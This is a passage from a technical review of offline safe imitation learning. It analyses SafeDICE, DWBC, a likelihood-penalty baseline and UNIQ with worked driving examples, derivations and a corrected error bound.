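The equivalence does not depend on having the right α. Because the flow constraint is linear, the target (d_U − α̂ d_N)/(1−α̂) satisfies it for any guess α̂ that leaves no entry negative. If the guess is too low, SafeDICE matches the same partly unsafe mixture as DWBC with the same η, and the constraint does not correct this. The target satisfies the constraint even if the unsafe drivers in the archive behave differently from the labeled ones, as long as both datasets record complete runs from the same starting states.

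The constraint can therefore change the result in three situations. First, the discriminator may misestimate x. Second, the guess α̂ may be so high that some entries of the target are negative and have to be clipped. Third, the recordings may break the flow constraint, for example if a crash recorder kept only the last thirty seconds, so that every unsafe run began in the middle of a trip. Complete recordings can also break it slightly. With γ = 0.99, as in Jang and colleagues' experiments, the constraint puts 1% of the total time on the starting step, but that step makes up only 0.1% of a thousand-step recording. Their pseudocode averages over D_U without any stated discounting of later steps.

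An experiment by Xu, Li and colleagues supports the idea that successful cloning depends mainly on an accurate density ratio. They trained a discriminator on an offline dataset and an additional expert dataset, and converted its output into a density ratio. They then cloned the offline data weighted by that ratio, dropping pairs whose ratio fell below a threshold. They did not enforce a flow constraint. The cloned policy scored higher on average across locomotion, maze and kitchen tasks than leading offline reinforcement learning methods that had access to rewards. They call this method an oracle baseline because such expert data is normally unavailable, as it is in the unsafe-label problem.

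### The Six Rooms demonstration

Jang and colleagues illustrate SafeDICE in the Six Rooms gridworld, where a plain clone takes both the safe and the unsafe route. They designed the safe and unsafe policies to behave similarly in some cells and differently in others, so the learner has to keep the shared behavior and remove only the unsafe part. They report no scores for this experiment, only maps with arrows for action probabilities and shading for the time spent in each cell.

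SafeDICE's policy follows the safe route and never takes the unsafe one. Preference-based policy learning (PPL) does the same. It trains a reward model to rank unlabeled trajectories above unsafe ones and uses the model's output as cloning weights. This gridworld therefore gives no reason to prefer SafeDICE to PPL. DWBC comes close to this result only at some values of η. DExperts, which here subtracts a multiple of a cloned unsafe policy from a policy cloned from the archive, sometimes takes the unsafe route and sometimes behaves unlike any of the demonstrations. Jang and colleagues repeated the comparison in other gridworlds, including one where the labeled and unlabeled unsafe runs differ.

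The maps match what we would expect from the equivalence. A gridworld has few state-action pairs and each recurs often, so the ratio is easy to estimate and DWBC should need only a good η. SafeDICE's practical advantage in Six Rooms was finding a suitable α without a search.

### What the flow constraint does when the estimates are wrong

Combining the formula for w with the cloning step shows how the constraint acts. The term ν(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when cloning compares actions, and the policy is

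π(a|s) ∝ π_U(a|s) × (1 − α x(s,a)) × exp(γ E_{s′}[ν(s′)]).

The first two factors are weighted cloning. Only the third is new, and it depends on where the action leads.

Suppose a road forks at the first step into two lanes that never rejoin. Safe drivers take the left lane on 90% of trips, and unsafe drivers take the right lane on 90%. Half of the archive is unsafe, and α is known. With γ = 0.9, a tenth of the discounted time falls on the fork and the rest on the lanes. With exact ratios, the weight is 0.9 for everything on the left and 0.1 for everything on the right. If the discriminator is uninformative only at the fork or only on the lanes, with x = 1 for both left and right there, minimizing the KL divergence by hand gives the following results.

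| Discriminator | Weighted cloning goes right | SafeDICE goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Exact everywhere | 10% | 10% |
| Uninformative at the fork, exact in the lanes | 50% | 12% |
| Exact at the fork, uninformative in the lanes | 10% | 45% |

Weighted cloning uses only the weights at the fork. Low weights in the right lane do not help, because by then the car is already in that lane and every action available there has the same low weight. SafeDICE combines evidence from the whole trip, weighting each part by the time spent in it. In the second row, the clear evidence in the lanes makes up for the lack of evidence at the fork. In the third row, the long uninformative stretch outweighs the one step at which the discriminator was right.

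The constraint should therefore help when unsafe choices lead to long stretches of recognizably unsafe states, but hurt when the evidence is brief and the discriminator misses the differences that follow. If the lanes rejoined right after the fork, both methods would go right 10% of the time in the third row, since nothing afterwards would depend on the choice.

To test the constraint's contribution, Jang and colleagues trained three versions of SafeDICE on the walking robot, each over five runs: one with the constraint, one without it, and one without the labeled unsafe demonstrations. Removing either the constraint or the demonstrations made performance worse. They report learning curves for return and the three safety measures but no table of final scores, and they do not describe how they removed the constraint. By the derivation above, SafeDICE without the constraint should be weighted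 cloning with weights proportional to 1 − α̂x.

The result suggests that the constraint helped on this task. Since SafeDICE picks α̂ low enough to avoid negative entries, the improvement probably came from errors in the estimated ratio or from recordings that break the flow constraint, and the experiment does not separate the two. The walking task may suit the constraint well because a robot that walks too fast does so for many steps in a row, as in the second row of the table. A task with rare, brief violations would be a harder test, but Jang and colleagues report the ablation only for the walking robot.

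The ablation is also better evidence about the constraint than SafeDICE's lead over DWBC on the same robot, because those two methods differ in the discriminator's loss and inputs too.

### Do the learned weights satisfy the constraint?

Two papers from 2025 cast doubt on the corrections that many recent DICE methods learn. The loss for ν depends on the value of the current state and on that of the next, and the two gradients can work against each other and slow training. Developers of newer methods often use a semi-gradient instead, meaning that they treat ν(s′) as a fixed number when updating ν(s), and they replace the starting states with states from the whole dataset. Kim and colleagues show that this changes the problem being solved. At the optimum, the weights satisfy

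Σ_a π_D(a|s) w(s,a) = 1 in every state,

where π_D is the policy behind the data. Such a w is a ratio of action probabilities, π/π_D, and not a ratio of stationary distributions. It generally violates the flow constraint. Xu, Li and colleagues independently proved the same result.

Kim and colleagues checked the methods exactly on small, randomly generated problems. They found no violation for OptiDICE, which uses the full gradient, and clear violations for the semi-gradient methods. They also used the weights to estimate the returns of learned policies on three simulated robots. The root-mean-square error was between 88 and 112 with the semi-gradient weights, and between 9 and 26 when they first recovered how much time the policy spends in each state.

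The criticism does not apply to SafeDICE's published losses, which keep the starting states and contain ν(s′) inside the exponential. Minimizing them with the full gradient enforces the flow constraint, apart from the bias from using single next states and the limits of the network. Switching to the semi-gradient to speed up training would mean the constraint is no longer enforced.

The loss would also affect the policy. Kim and colleagues show that semi-gradient training approximately solves a problem that penalizes differences in action probabilities at each state, while the reward still accumulates over the whole run. In the fork example, a car in the right lane would receive a low r at every step, but the penalty for departing from the archive's behavior would apply only once, at the fork. Even with exact ratios, the resulting policy would go right on about three trips in ten billion,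 whereas safe drivers go right on one trip in ten. SafeDICE's full-gradient solution matches the safe drivers' rate because its divergence penalty also accumulates along the lane.

Valid corrections could also help estimate the policy's cost before anyone runs it. If someone later scored the archive for cost, the estimate would be the average of w(s,a) times cost over the unlabeled data. Such estimates still need a safety margin. Lee and colleagues found that policies trained to keep the estimated cost under a limit could substantially exceed that limit in the actual environment, because a finite dataset leaves estimation error. COptiDICE therefore constrains an upper bound on the cost.

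The full gradient also has a drawback. It gives almost no weight to states that only unsafe drivers visit, so cloning gives the policy very little guidance there. Xu, Li and colleagues regard low weights in bad states as an advantage, since a network that clones actions from those states may carry poor habits over to similar ones. Kim and colleagues object that the policy learns nothing where the weights are zero, and they give this as one reason why semi-gradient methods do better on large continuous tasks. SafeDICE's exponential weights never reach zero exactly, but they can come close. The policy would then learn very little from the recordings about how to recover if the car drifts into a dangerous state.

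## How is the unsafe share of the unlabeled data estimated?

Exact subtraction in DWBC and the target distribution in SafeDICE both require α, the unsafe share of the unlabeled data. The labeled and unlabeled datasets determine only an upper limit on α, so estimating a single value requires a further assumption.

### Why the data do not determine α

At the amber light, half of the archive came from unsafe drivers, and safe drivers never accelerated. Suppose instead that only 20% of the archive is unsafe, and that safe drivers brake 37.5% of the time, coast 40% and accelerate 22.5%. Mixing these drivers with the same unsafe ones gives an archive with 30% braking, 40% coasting and 30% accelerating, exactly as before. The labeled data are the same too, so the two cases are impossible to distinguish, even with unlimited data of both kinds.

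The same construction works for any mixture. For every β between 0 and α,

d_U = β d_N + (1−β) d_P′, where d_P′ = [(1−α) d_P + (α−β) d_N] / (1−β).

The alternative "safe" distribution d_P′ includes some of the unsafe behavior, and at β = 0 it is the whole archive. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives this decomposition for classification problems with labels for only one class. All the alternatives satisfy the Bellman flow constraint, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

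Subtracting β d_N from d_U must leave no negative entries, so β cannot exceed the smallest value of d_U/d_N, which is 0.5 and occurs at the amber light. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) calls this limit the maximum proportion of the known component in the mixture.

### SafeDICE takes the largest possible share

Jang and colleagues set α to the upper limit:

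α̂ = min over (s,a) of d_U(s,a) / d_N(s,a).

Substituting the blend equation for d_U shows when this is right:

α̂ = α + (1−α) m, where m = min over (s,a) of d_P(s,a) / d_N(s,a).

If the ratios are exact, the rule never underestimates α. The estimate is exact when m is zero, meaning that unsafe drivers show some behavior that safe drivers never show. It is nearly exact when safe drivers show that behavior very rarely. Jang and colleagues argue that such behavior must exist because the two policies differ.

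That argument is too strong, since two policies can differ even if safe drivers fairly often do everything that unsafe drivers do. Suppose speeds on a road follow bell curves, with a mean of 50 km/h for safe drivers and 60 km/h for unsafe ones, and a standard deviation of 5 km/h for both. The ratio d_P/d_N is 0.14 at 60 km/h and 0.002 at 70 km/h, and it approaches zero as speed increases, so the premise holds in the limit. But if the standard deviation for safe drivers is 10 km/h instead, the ratio never drops below 0.26. Unlabeled data that is 30% unsafe would then give α̂ = 0.48.

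Statisticians call this task mixture-proportion estimation. The goal is to estimate one component's share of a two-component mixture, given samples from the mixture and from that component. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) credits Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) with the first treatment that assumes no particular shape for the distributions. Their condition, irreducibility, requires that the unseen component is not a mixture containing the known one. Here, the safe distribution must not contain a scaled-down copy of the whole unsafe distribution, which is the limiting form of the premise m = 0. The 2013 paper notes that the condition can hold even when both components cover the same range, as with the bell curves of equal width.

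Irreducibility makes α identifiable, but α can still be hard to estimate. In the equal-width example, the most informative speeds are in the far tail, where there are few recordings. Garg and colleagues note that under irreducibility alone, any estimator can converge arbitrarily slowly. Many later methods therefore assume an anchor set, a region where the known component occurs and the unseen one does not, such as accelerating in the amber-light example. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) relies on an equivalent assumption. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) gives a correction that removes the bias of such estimators under a more general condition. Here, the learner cannot easily check any of these conditions because they concern the safe distribution, for which it has no labeled samples.

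The premise also appears in imitation learning outside the unsafe-label problem. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of each demonstrator's data is optimal, using the demonstrators' identities instead of quality labels. It assumes anchor points for both optimal and suboptimal behavior, and an expert judges a few state-action pairs to identify which group is optimal. The errors stayed below 0.004 when the true shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. When all the shares lay between 0.05 and 0.15, the errors rose to between 0.03 and 0.13, as large as many of the shares. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrators being too similar.

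### A correction to SafeDICE's error bound

Jang and colleagues support their rule with a proposition about d̂_P = (d_U − α̂ d_N)/(1−α̂), their estimate of the true safe distribution d_P. By this proposition, if m is at most ε, the total variation distance between d_P and d̂_P (half the sum of their absolute differences) is at most ε/(1+ε).

The proof in their appendix contains a sign error, and the stated bound is slightly too small. The corrected algebra here is not from their paper. From the formula for α̂,

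1 − α̂ = 1 − α − (1−α) m = (1−α)(1−m).

The appendix has a plus sign before the last term of the middle expression, which turns 1−m into 1+m. The numerator of the estimate is (1−α)(d_P − m d_N), so the correct result is

d̂_P = (d_P − m d_N) / (1−m).

With 1+m in the denominator, the entries would not add up to one. Subtracting d_P from the correct estimate gives

d̂_P − d_P = m (d_P − d_N) / (1−m),

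and so the error is m/(1−m) times the total variation distance between d_P and d_N. Because d_P is at least m d_N everywhere, the two distributions overlap by at least m, and the distance between them is at most 1−m. The error is therefore at most m, which gives a bound of ε.

An example with two actions shows that the published bound can fail. Let d_N = (1, 0) and d_P = (0.2, 0.8), so that m = 0.2. The estimate is (0, 1), which is 0.2 from d_P, but the published bound is 0.2/1.2 ≈ 0.167. The distance equals the corrected bound, so no smaller bound in terms of ε alone is possible.

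The correction changes little when ε is small. At ε = 0.05, the bound goes from 0.048 to 0.05, and Jang and colleagues' conclusion that the error vanishes as ε goes to zero still holds. In the example, the rule removes an action that safe drivers take 20% of the time, because unsafe drivers take it all the time. With exact ratios, the rule can err only in this way, by subtracting too much of d_N.

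### From exact ratios to a trained discriminator

During training, SafeDICE has only the discriminator's output c, not the exact ratios. Since d_U/d_N = 1/c − 1, Jang and colleagues compute 1/c − 1 for every unlabeled pair, take the smallest value, and subtract 0.00001 to keep the logarithm in the reward finite. The estimate α̂ therefore depends only on the largest discriminator output in the unlabeled data.

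The table below shows the effect on an archive that is 30% unsafe. The correct maximum for c is 0.77 if some behavior is exclusive to unsafe drivers. The last column shows the unsafe share that remains after subtracting too little, calculated with the formula from the discussion of DWBC, where η has the role of α̂.

| Largest output c | α̂ | Unsafe share left in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.30 | 0% |
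| 0.85 | 0.18 | 15% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 21% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 26% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 29% |

One overconfident output of 0.95 among millions of accurate ones would therefore undo most of the subtraction. At α̂ = 0, the reward is zero for every pair and the target is d_U, so SafeDICE imitates all of the unlabeled data, including the unsafe part.

Large outliers are likely because the minimum is taken over so many pairs, about two million in D_U for the walking robot. Suppose that 100,000 of them show exclusively unsafe behavior and should get an output of 0.77, but that the discriminator's log-odds, log(c/(1−c)), have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Most of these outputs would lie between 0.67 and 0.85, which is respectable for a classifier, but the largest would be about 0.97, and α̂ would be about 0.03 instead of 0.30. The real effect should be weaker because a network's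 errors on similar inputs are not independent, and the gradient penalty weakens it further by smoothing the outputs. But the errors still bias α̂ toward zero, so the rule may well underestimate α with learned ratios, even though it can only overestimate α with exact ones.

Overfitting can also make α̂ too high. A network that memorizes which dataset each pair came from gives low outputs on all unlabeled pairs. If none of them reaches 0.5, α̂ exceeds 1 and the reward is undefined.

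Real differences between the datasets can have the same effect as an outlier. If one maneuver makes up 2% of the labeled unsafe driving but only 0.1% of the archive, α̂ is at most 0.05, however common other unsafe driving is in the archive.

Garg and colleagues' Best Bin Estimation uses the classifier only to sort held-out examples, then counts how many fall above a threshold. If 40% of the labeled unsafe pairs and 12% of the unlabeled pairs lie above it, the estimated unsafe share is 0.12/0.40 = 0.30. One absurd output shifts these counts by only one pair, so the estimate doesn't rely on any single output. The method uses a confidence bound to choose the threshold, since a high one leaves few examples to count and a low one lets in too many safe pairs. With unlimited data, the remaining bias is (1−α) times the ratio of safe to unsafe pairs in the bin. This has the same form as SafeDICE's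 (1−α)m, but is averaged over many pairs.

On image and text datasets with a true share of 0.5, this method's average error ranged from 0.01 for film reviews to about 0.18 for the hardest image tasks. Garg and colleagues obtained these figures by using the true labels to find the best point to stop training the classifier. With further training, the classifier memorized the unlabeled examples and the estimates got worse. Garg and colleagues propose a procedure that alternates between estimating the share and retraining the classifier without the unlabeled examples that look most like the labeled class. Its estimates did not get worse as training continued. Estimates that collapse to zero are a familiar problem in this literature. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier method, DEDPUL, whose developer acknowledges that it often returns zero and needs a fallback.

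Bin counting could replace the minimum in SafeDICE, but its guarantees assume independent examples. Ten unsafe runs of a thousand steps each provide 10,000 state-action pairs, but most are nearly identical to their neighbors and therefore not independent. Holding out some runs for counting would also leave fewer for training the discriminator.

### The test with fixed values of α

To test the rule, Jang and colleagues trained SafeDICE on the walking robot with α fixed at each of nine values from 0 to 0.8, and compared these runs with runs where the rule chose α. Performance varied with α, and the rule did best. They present learning curves without a table of final scores, and don't report the α̂ that the rule chose or the true α.

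When a fixed α is larger than α̂, the expression inside the reward's logarithm is negative for some pairs, so Jang and colleagues clipped it. Below α̂, the expression is positive for every pair, so clipping should change little or nothing. The comparison with smaller fixed values is therefore fair, but the comparison with larger ones tests the effect of clipping as well as α. The rule beat a fixed α of 0 and several values just above 0, so α̂ probably did not collapse toward 0 on this task.

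The average costs that Jang and colleagues report allow a rough check on all five of their tasks. If a policy behaves like a blend of the safe and unsafe policies, its unsafe share can be calculated from its average cost. If α is the plain clone's unsafe share and ρ is the share remaining in SafeDICE's policy, the subtraction formula gives α̂ = (α − ρ)/(1 − ρ).

| Task | Unsafe share, plain clone | Unsafe share, SafeDICE | Implied α̂ |
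|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | 30% | 4% | 0.27 |
| Pole balancing | 46% | 34% | 0.18 |
| Four-legged robot | 36% | 23% | 0.17 |
| Reaching goals | 40% | 27% | 0.17 |
| Pressing buttons | 56% | 38% | 0.29 |

On the walking robot, the implied α̂ is close to α. On the other four tasks it is about half of α or less, as we would expect if overconfident outputs pulled the minimum down. But the calculation attributes the whole shortfall to α̂, and errors in the density ratio or the final cloning step could cause some or all of it. The only published test of the rule is on the walking robot, where the rule seems to have worked best. Reporting α̂ next to the true share for every task would show whether the estimate is too low on the others.

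Jang and colleagues call SafeDICE "hyperparameter-free". This is fair in one important respect, because choosing α does not require running unsafe candidate policies, whereas choosing η for DWBC did. But α̂ depends on the discriminator's largest output, which depends on other hyperparameters: the network's size, its training length and the gradient penalty, set at 0.1. The experiments do not show how α̂ responds to these.

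A user with time to label some trips could avoid the identification problem by reviewing a random sample from the archive. If 30 of 100 sampled trips are unsafe, the estimated unsafe share is 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points. This estimate requires no assumption about exclusive behavior, and the review would also produce 70 labeled safe trips.

Some methods do not need α. The blend equation gives d_P/d_N = (d_U/d_N − α)/(1−α), which rises with d_U/d_N for any α, so the learner can rank pairs from most to least safe by d_U/d_N alone. Seo and colleagues observe the same for labeled safe data, where an unknown share only shifts the threshold between safe and unsafe pairs. A method that ranks pairs still needs a threshold or a rule for how steeply to reduce the weights.

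## Can a policy simply be pushed away from unsafe demonstrations?

Subtracting unsafe behavior requires a density ratio and an estimate of α. A more direct idea is to copy the archive while making the actions in D_N less likely. Jang and colleagues tested this idea as a baseline, which they adapted from DExperts:

minimize over π: −E_{(s,a) from D_U} [log π(a|s)] + λ E_{(s,a) from D_N} [log π(a|s)].

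The first term is plain behavior cloning. The second penalizes the policy for giving high probability to unsafe actions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method doesn't require training a discriminator.

### Why the likelihood penalty is fragile

This loss is closely related to the methods described so far. Collecting the terms for one state-action pair gives

−(d_U − λ d_N) log π(a|s) = −d_U (1 − λx) log π(a|s),

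which is the loss of weighted cloning with weight 1 − λx. With λ = α, these are the exact weights derived earlier. Jang and colleagues do not point this out, but it means that the baseline's failures come from a wrong λ and from limited data.

A wrong λ does more damage here than in DWBC. Take the earlier bell curves of equal width, with mean speeds of 50 km/h for safe drivers and 60 km/h for unsafe ones, and suppose that half of the archive is unsafe. If the policy is a single bell curve of fixed width, the loss is lowest at a mean speed of

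(55 − 60λ) / (1 − λ).

At λ = 0.5 this is 50 km/h, as it should be. At λ = 0.8 it is 35 km/h, three standard deviations below the safe average, so the policy drives at a speed that almost nobody in the data chose. If the policy also learns the width of its curve, the loss at λ = 0.8 has no minimum, because narrowing the curve away from the unsafe speeds always lowers the loss further. DWBC avoids this because its weights cannot become negative.

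With finite data, any λ above zero can cause the same problem. A flexible network can memorize the unsafe pairs, as DWBC's discriminator can, and then keep lowering their probability without worsening the first term. Because the same parameters determine the network's actions in nearby states, lowering these probabilities indefinitely can make the policy worse in those states.

On the walking robot, Jang and colleagues tried eight values of λ from 0.01 to 0.8 and kept the best. That policy had an average cost of 173, against 152 for the plain clone, and violated the constraint in 27% of runs, against 22%. The standard errors of the two costs are 11 and 5, so the increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. On their other four tasks, the average cost was within 2 of the plain clone's. A very small λ is almost plain cloning, so a search over λ should do at least about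 as well as the clone, and here it did no better.

They also report that results on the walking robot varied greatly with λ, and that some policies degenerated into abnormal behavior. This happened often with few unsafe demonstrations, and safety was still poor with 50. This fits the explanation above, since fewer labeled pairs are easier to memorize.

The gridworld version of the baseline, which subtracts λ times the cloned unsafe policy π_N from π_U, has a different flaw. Rewriting the formula for d_P in terms of policies gives

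π_P(a|s) ∝ π_U(a|s) − α [d_N(s)/d_U(s)] π_N(a|s),

where d_N(s) and d_U(s) are the shares of time spent in the state. The right multiple therefore changes from state to state. It is zero where unsafe runs never go, and the cloned unsafe policy is arbitrary in those places because it has no data. Subtracting a fixed multiple of an arbitrary policy could explain why this version sometimes behaved unlike any demonstration.

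### Maximizing the distance between distributions

The same idea can be applied to stationary distributions, with a divergence in place of a likelihood. Jang and colleagues consider this objective before they introduce SafeDICE:

minimize over d: −KL(d ‖ d_N) + κ KL(d ‖ d_U), subject to the Bellman flow constraint.

The first term rewards distance from unsafe behavior, and the second keeps the policy near the archive. Jang and colleagues reject the objective because the KL divergence has no upper bound, so the first term can go to minus infinity.

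At the amber light, unsafe drivers never brake, so KL(d ‖ d_N) is infinite for any policy that brakes at all. The objective is then minus infinity whether the policy brakes 1% of the time or every time, so it can't be used to distinguish a good policy from a bad one. The problem comes from braking, which only safe drivers do and which the learner should find.

Splitting the logarithms shows what the objective rewards:

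−KL(d ‖ d_N) + κ KL(d ‖ d_U) = (κ − 1) KL(d ‖ d_U) + E_d[log x].

The last term is linear in d, and the KL divergence is convex, so the objective is convex when κ is at least 1. When κ is below 1, moving the policy away from the archive improves the objective, as does moving it away from the unsafe data. When κ equals 1, only the linear term is left, and some deterministic policy is optimal. The objective can still blow up when it is convex, because log x is minus infinity wherever x is zero.

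For κ above 1, this is a reinforcement learning problem with reward −log x and a penalty for leaving the archive. SafeDICE solves a problem of the same form. At κ = 2 the penalties are equally strong, and the problems differ only in the reward, which in SafeDICE is log[(1 − αx)/(1 − α)]. The table compares the two rewards for α = 0.5.

| Density ratio x | Reward −log x | SafeDICE's reward |
|---|---|---|
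| 0 | +∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | −0.64 | −2.30 |
| 2 | −0.69 | −∞ |

SafeDICE's reward levels off as x falls, since a pair that is almost certainly safe can't become much safer. It drops without limit as x approaches 1/α, where a pair is certainly unsafe. The reward −log x instead gives an unlimited bonus for behavior unlike the unsafe drivers' and only a mild penalty for behavior unique to them.

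The unlimited bonus is a particular problem when there are few labels. Ten unsafe trajectories leave out many states and actions by chance. The estimated x is low there, so the reward is highest where the learner has the least evidence about unsafe behavior. A car might learn to prefer one suburb because none of the labeled crashes happened there.

### The amber light with a small amount of smoothing

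The answer becomes finite if unsafe drivers brake 1% of the time, so that d_N = (0.01, 0.39, 0.60) for braking, coasting and accelerating. The safe policy is still (0.60, 0.40, 0) and half of the archive is unsafe, so d_U = (0.305, 0.395, 0.30). The results below were calculated for this example and are not from any of the papers.

With one state, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

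d ∝ d_U x^(−1/(κ−1)).

For κ = 2 this is d_U²/d_N, which equals 9.30 for braking, 0.40 for coasting and 0.15 for accelerating. Dividing each value by their sum gives a policy of about (0.94, 0.04, 0.02). This policy coasts only about 4% of the time, although coasting is harmless and safe drivers do it 40% of the time. The table shows the policy for other values of κ.

| Policy | Brake | Coast | Accelerate |
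|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 1.5 | 99.8% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| κ = 2 | 94.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| κ = 3 | 73.4% | 17.3% | 9.2% |
| κ = 5 | 52.5% | 29.0% | 18.5% |
| Safe drivers | 60% | 40% | 0% |

No value of κ recovers the safe policy. A small κ removes coasting along with accelerating, and a large κ leaves much of the accelerating. Even at κ = 2, the car would accelerate at least once on 14% of trips with ten such lights. SafeDICE's rule gives α̂ = 0.5 for the same smoothed data, and the subtraction then returns exactly 60%, 40% and 0%.

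The result at κ = 2 also depends heavily on how often unsafe drivers brake, which is hard to estimate because they rarely do. If they brake 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, coasting falls from 4.1% to 0.4%.

### How UNIQ works

UNIQ (2024) is the most developed attempt to train a policy by maximizing its distance from unsafe behavior. It uses a different distance and builds on inverse Q-learning, which imitates demonstrations by learning a value function and deriving both a reward and a policy from it. *No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025) appears to be a later version of the same cooperative inverse Q-learning method. The details and results below come from the 2024 preprint.

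The method starts by choosing a reward function r and a policy π together:

minimize over r and π: E_{d_N}[r] − E_d[r] − H(π) + ψ(r),

where d is the policy's stationary distribution. The first two terms favor a reward that is low for the unsafe demonstrators and high for the learner. H(π) is the entropy, or randomness, of the policy, and ψ is a penalty that stops the reward from becoming extreme. For any fixed policy, the best reward makes the gap between learner and unsafe demonstrators as large as ψ allows, and the size of that gap serves as the distance between d and d_N.

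In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is trained to widen the gap between the learner and the expert, and the policy is trained to close it. In UNIQ, both are trained to widen the gap between the learner and the unsafe demonstrations. UNIQ calls this problem cooperative, and it avoids the instability of adversarial training.

The developers' formal statement of the result has the policy maximize distance minus entropy. This seems to be a sign error, because the loss above rewards entropy and their later steps depend on that.

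UNIQ next replaces the two unknowns with one function Q(s,a), the long-run value of taking an action in a state. For any reward, the best policy with an entropy bonus is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a).

The reward can be recovered from Q as well, by subtracting the discounted value of the next state: r_Q = Q(s,a) − γ E_{s′}[V(s′)]. Since that policy's average reward plus its entropy equals (1−γ) times the average V at the start of a run, the problem becomes

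minimize over Q: E_{d_N}[r_Q] − (1−γ) E_{ρ₀}[V] + ψ(r_Q).

The only average over unsafe behavior is the first term, and D_N is too small to estimate it well. UNIQ therefore moves the average to the unlabeled data, using

E_{d_N}[r_Q] = E_{d_U}[x r_Q].

Like SafeDICE, this occupancy correction needs the density ratio x. UNIQ trains two classifiers, one to recognize unsafe pairs and the other to recognize unlabeled pairs, and divides the first output by the second. At the optimum the two outputs sum to one, so a single discriminator would give the same ratio. UNIQ does not need α because it does not reconstruct d_P.

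Reading the policy directly from Q would be risky offline, since Q may be too high for actions that never occur in the recordings. UNIQ instead uses weighted cloning of the unlabeled data:

maximize over π: E_{(s,a) from D_U} [exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) log π(a|s)].

With samples from the archive, this yields the policy exp(Q − V) multiplied by π_U(a|s), so the policy favors actions that are common in the archive. The developers claim that it yields exactly exp(Q − V), which would be true if every action appeared equally often in the archive.

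This also weakens their claim that the occupancy correction makes the outcome independent of the quality of the unlabeled data. The correction removes that dependence from one term of the loss, but the unlabeled data still supplies the actions to clone and the pairs over which UNIQ averages ψ. In their experiments, the policy's cost on one car-navigation task rose from 15 to 53 as the safe share of the unlabeled data fell from one half to one seventeenth.

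### Does UNIQ avoid the two problems?

The choice of ψ determines whether UNIQ's objective is bounded. The preprint gives ψ(t) = t − t², which would make the loss unbounded below, because −t² falls without limit as the reward grows in magnitude. The theory requires a convex ψ, so the intended function is probably t² − t. Training succeeds in the published experiments, which suggests that the error is in the text, not the code.

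With the corrected sign, we can find the best reward for each pair by setting a derivative to zero:

r(s,a) = ½ (1 + w(s,a) − x(s,a)),

where w = d/d_U as before. Nothing here becomes infinite when x is zero, so UNIQ avoids the blow-up that makes the difference of KL divergences unusable. The corresponding distance is, apart from a constant, one quarter of the average of (w − x)² over the archive.

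This distance can still grow without limit if the policy spends much of its time on pairs that are very rare in the archive, because w is then huge. UNIQ relies on the cloning step to keep the policy close to the data, as its loss has no separate term for that.

In the formula, the reward rises with w, so the policy gets a higher reward for whatever it already does more often than the archive. This feedback is a drawback of the cooperative setup, because maximizing a convex distance is not a convex problem and different starting points can lead to different solutions. At the amber light, if the distance term were eight times as strong, coasting more than 99% of the time would be a local optimum, even though braking distinguishes safe drivers.

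UNIQ reduces the loss of harmless shared behavior but does not eliminate it. Its optimal policy brakes 67% of the time, coasts 24% and accelerates 9% on the original, unsmoothed amber-light data, given exact ratios, the corrected ψ and entropy measured relative to the archive (which the cloning step implies). This is much closer to the safe policy than the policy produced by the difference of KL divergences at κ = 2. But it still coasts much less than the safe drivers, who coast 40% of the time, and its remaining acceleration isn't caused by estimation error.

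Both effects arise because the objective measures how far a policy is from the unsafe drivers. Safe and unsafe drivers share much of their behavior, so a policy that matched the safe drivers exactly would not generally be the farthest from the unsafe ones. The UNIQ paper acknowledges part of this, listing as a limitation that an undesirable trajectory may contain good actions.

### What UNIQ's ablations show

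The developers trained two policies without unlabeled data. One used a version of the inverse Q-learning objective on the unsafe demonstrations alone, and the other minimized the likelihood of the unsafe actions. Both performed inconsistently and failed to learn a correct policy. This is strong evidence that avoiding unsafe behavior is not a complete method, because most of the ways to avoid it don't accomplish the task.

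The UNIQ paper also compared weighted cloning with the policy taken directly from Q, over five training seeds on four navigation tasks. The direct version fluctuated much more during training and was unreliable on some tasks. Since weighted cloning ties the policy to recorded actions, part of UNIQ's success comes from imitation.

In a third experiment, the developers varied the number of unsafe demonstrations from 25 to 500 on two navigation tasks, with an archive of 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe trajectories. More unsafe data generally lowered the cost of every method, and UNIQ benefited most. With enough unsafe data, UNIQ's cost fell below that of a policy cloned from safe demonstrations alone. The developers regard this as an advantage of avoiding unsafe behavior over imitating safe behavior.

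A policy with a lower cost than the safe demonstrations can also be a sign of overshooting. On the easiest setting of a button-pressing task, UNIQ had a cost of 12 and a return of 8.8, while a policy cloned from the safe demonstrations had a cost of 29 and a return of 16.4. The developers attribute UNIQ's low returns on such tasks to a lack of high-return options once unsafe actions are avoided. But the safe demonstrations for this task averaged a return of 15.6 at a cost of 24.4, just under the limit of 25, so the data did contain safe options with higher returns. A user who wants the lowest possible cost may accept UNIQ's lower return, but its policy does not match the safe behavior in the demonstrations.

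Overshooting did little harm on a simulated running robot with a speed limit. UNIQ's average cost was zero with ten, five or one labeled unsafe trajectory, and its return stayed within 4% of the safe demonstrators' average. The unsafe runs have an average cost of 627, against 14 for the safe ones, so speed alone should make the two easy to tell apart. A policy that slows down to avoid resembling the unsafe runs then also becomes more like the safe ones.

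None of these experiments isolates the effect of the distance objective. UNIQ's gains over SafeDICE could come from the objective, from the different way of estimating x, or from not having to choose α. A test of the objective alone would give both methods the same estimated ratios and cloning step, so that only the reward differed.

*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* introduces a follow-up, ContraDICE, which still maximizes a divergence from undesirable behavior but adds labeled expert demonstrations. Its objective is convex when the expert term outweighs the undesirable one.

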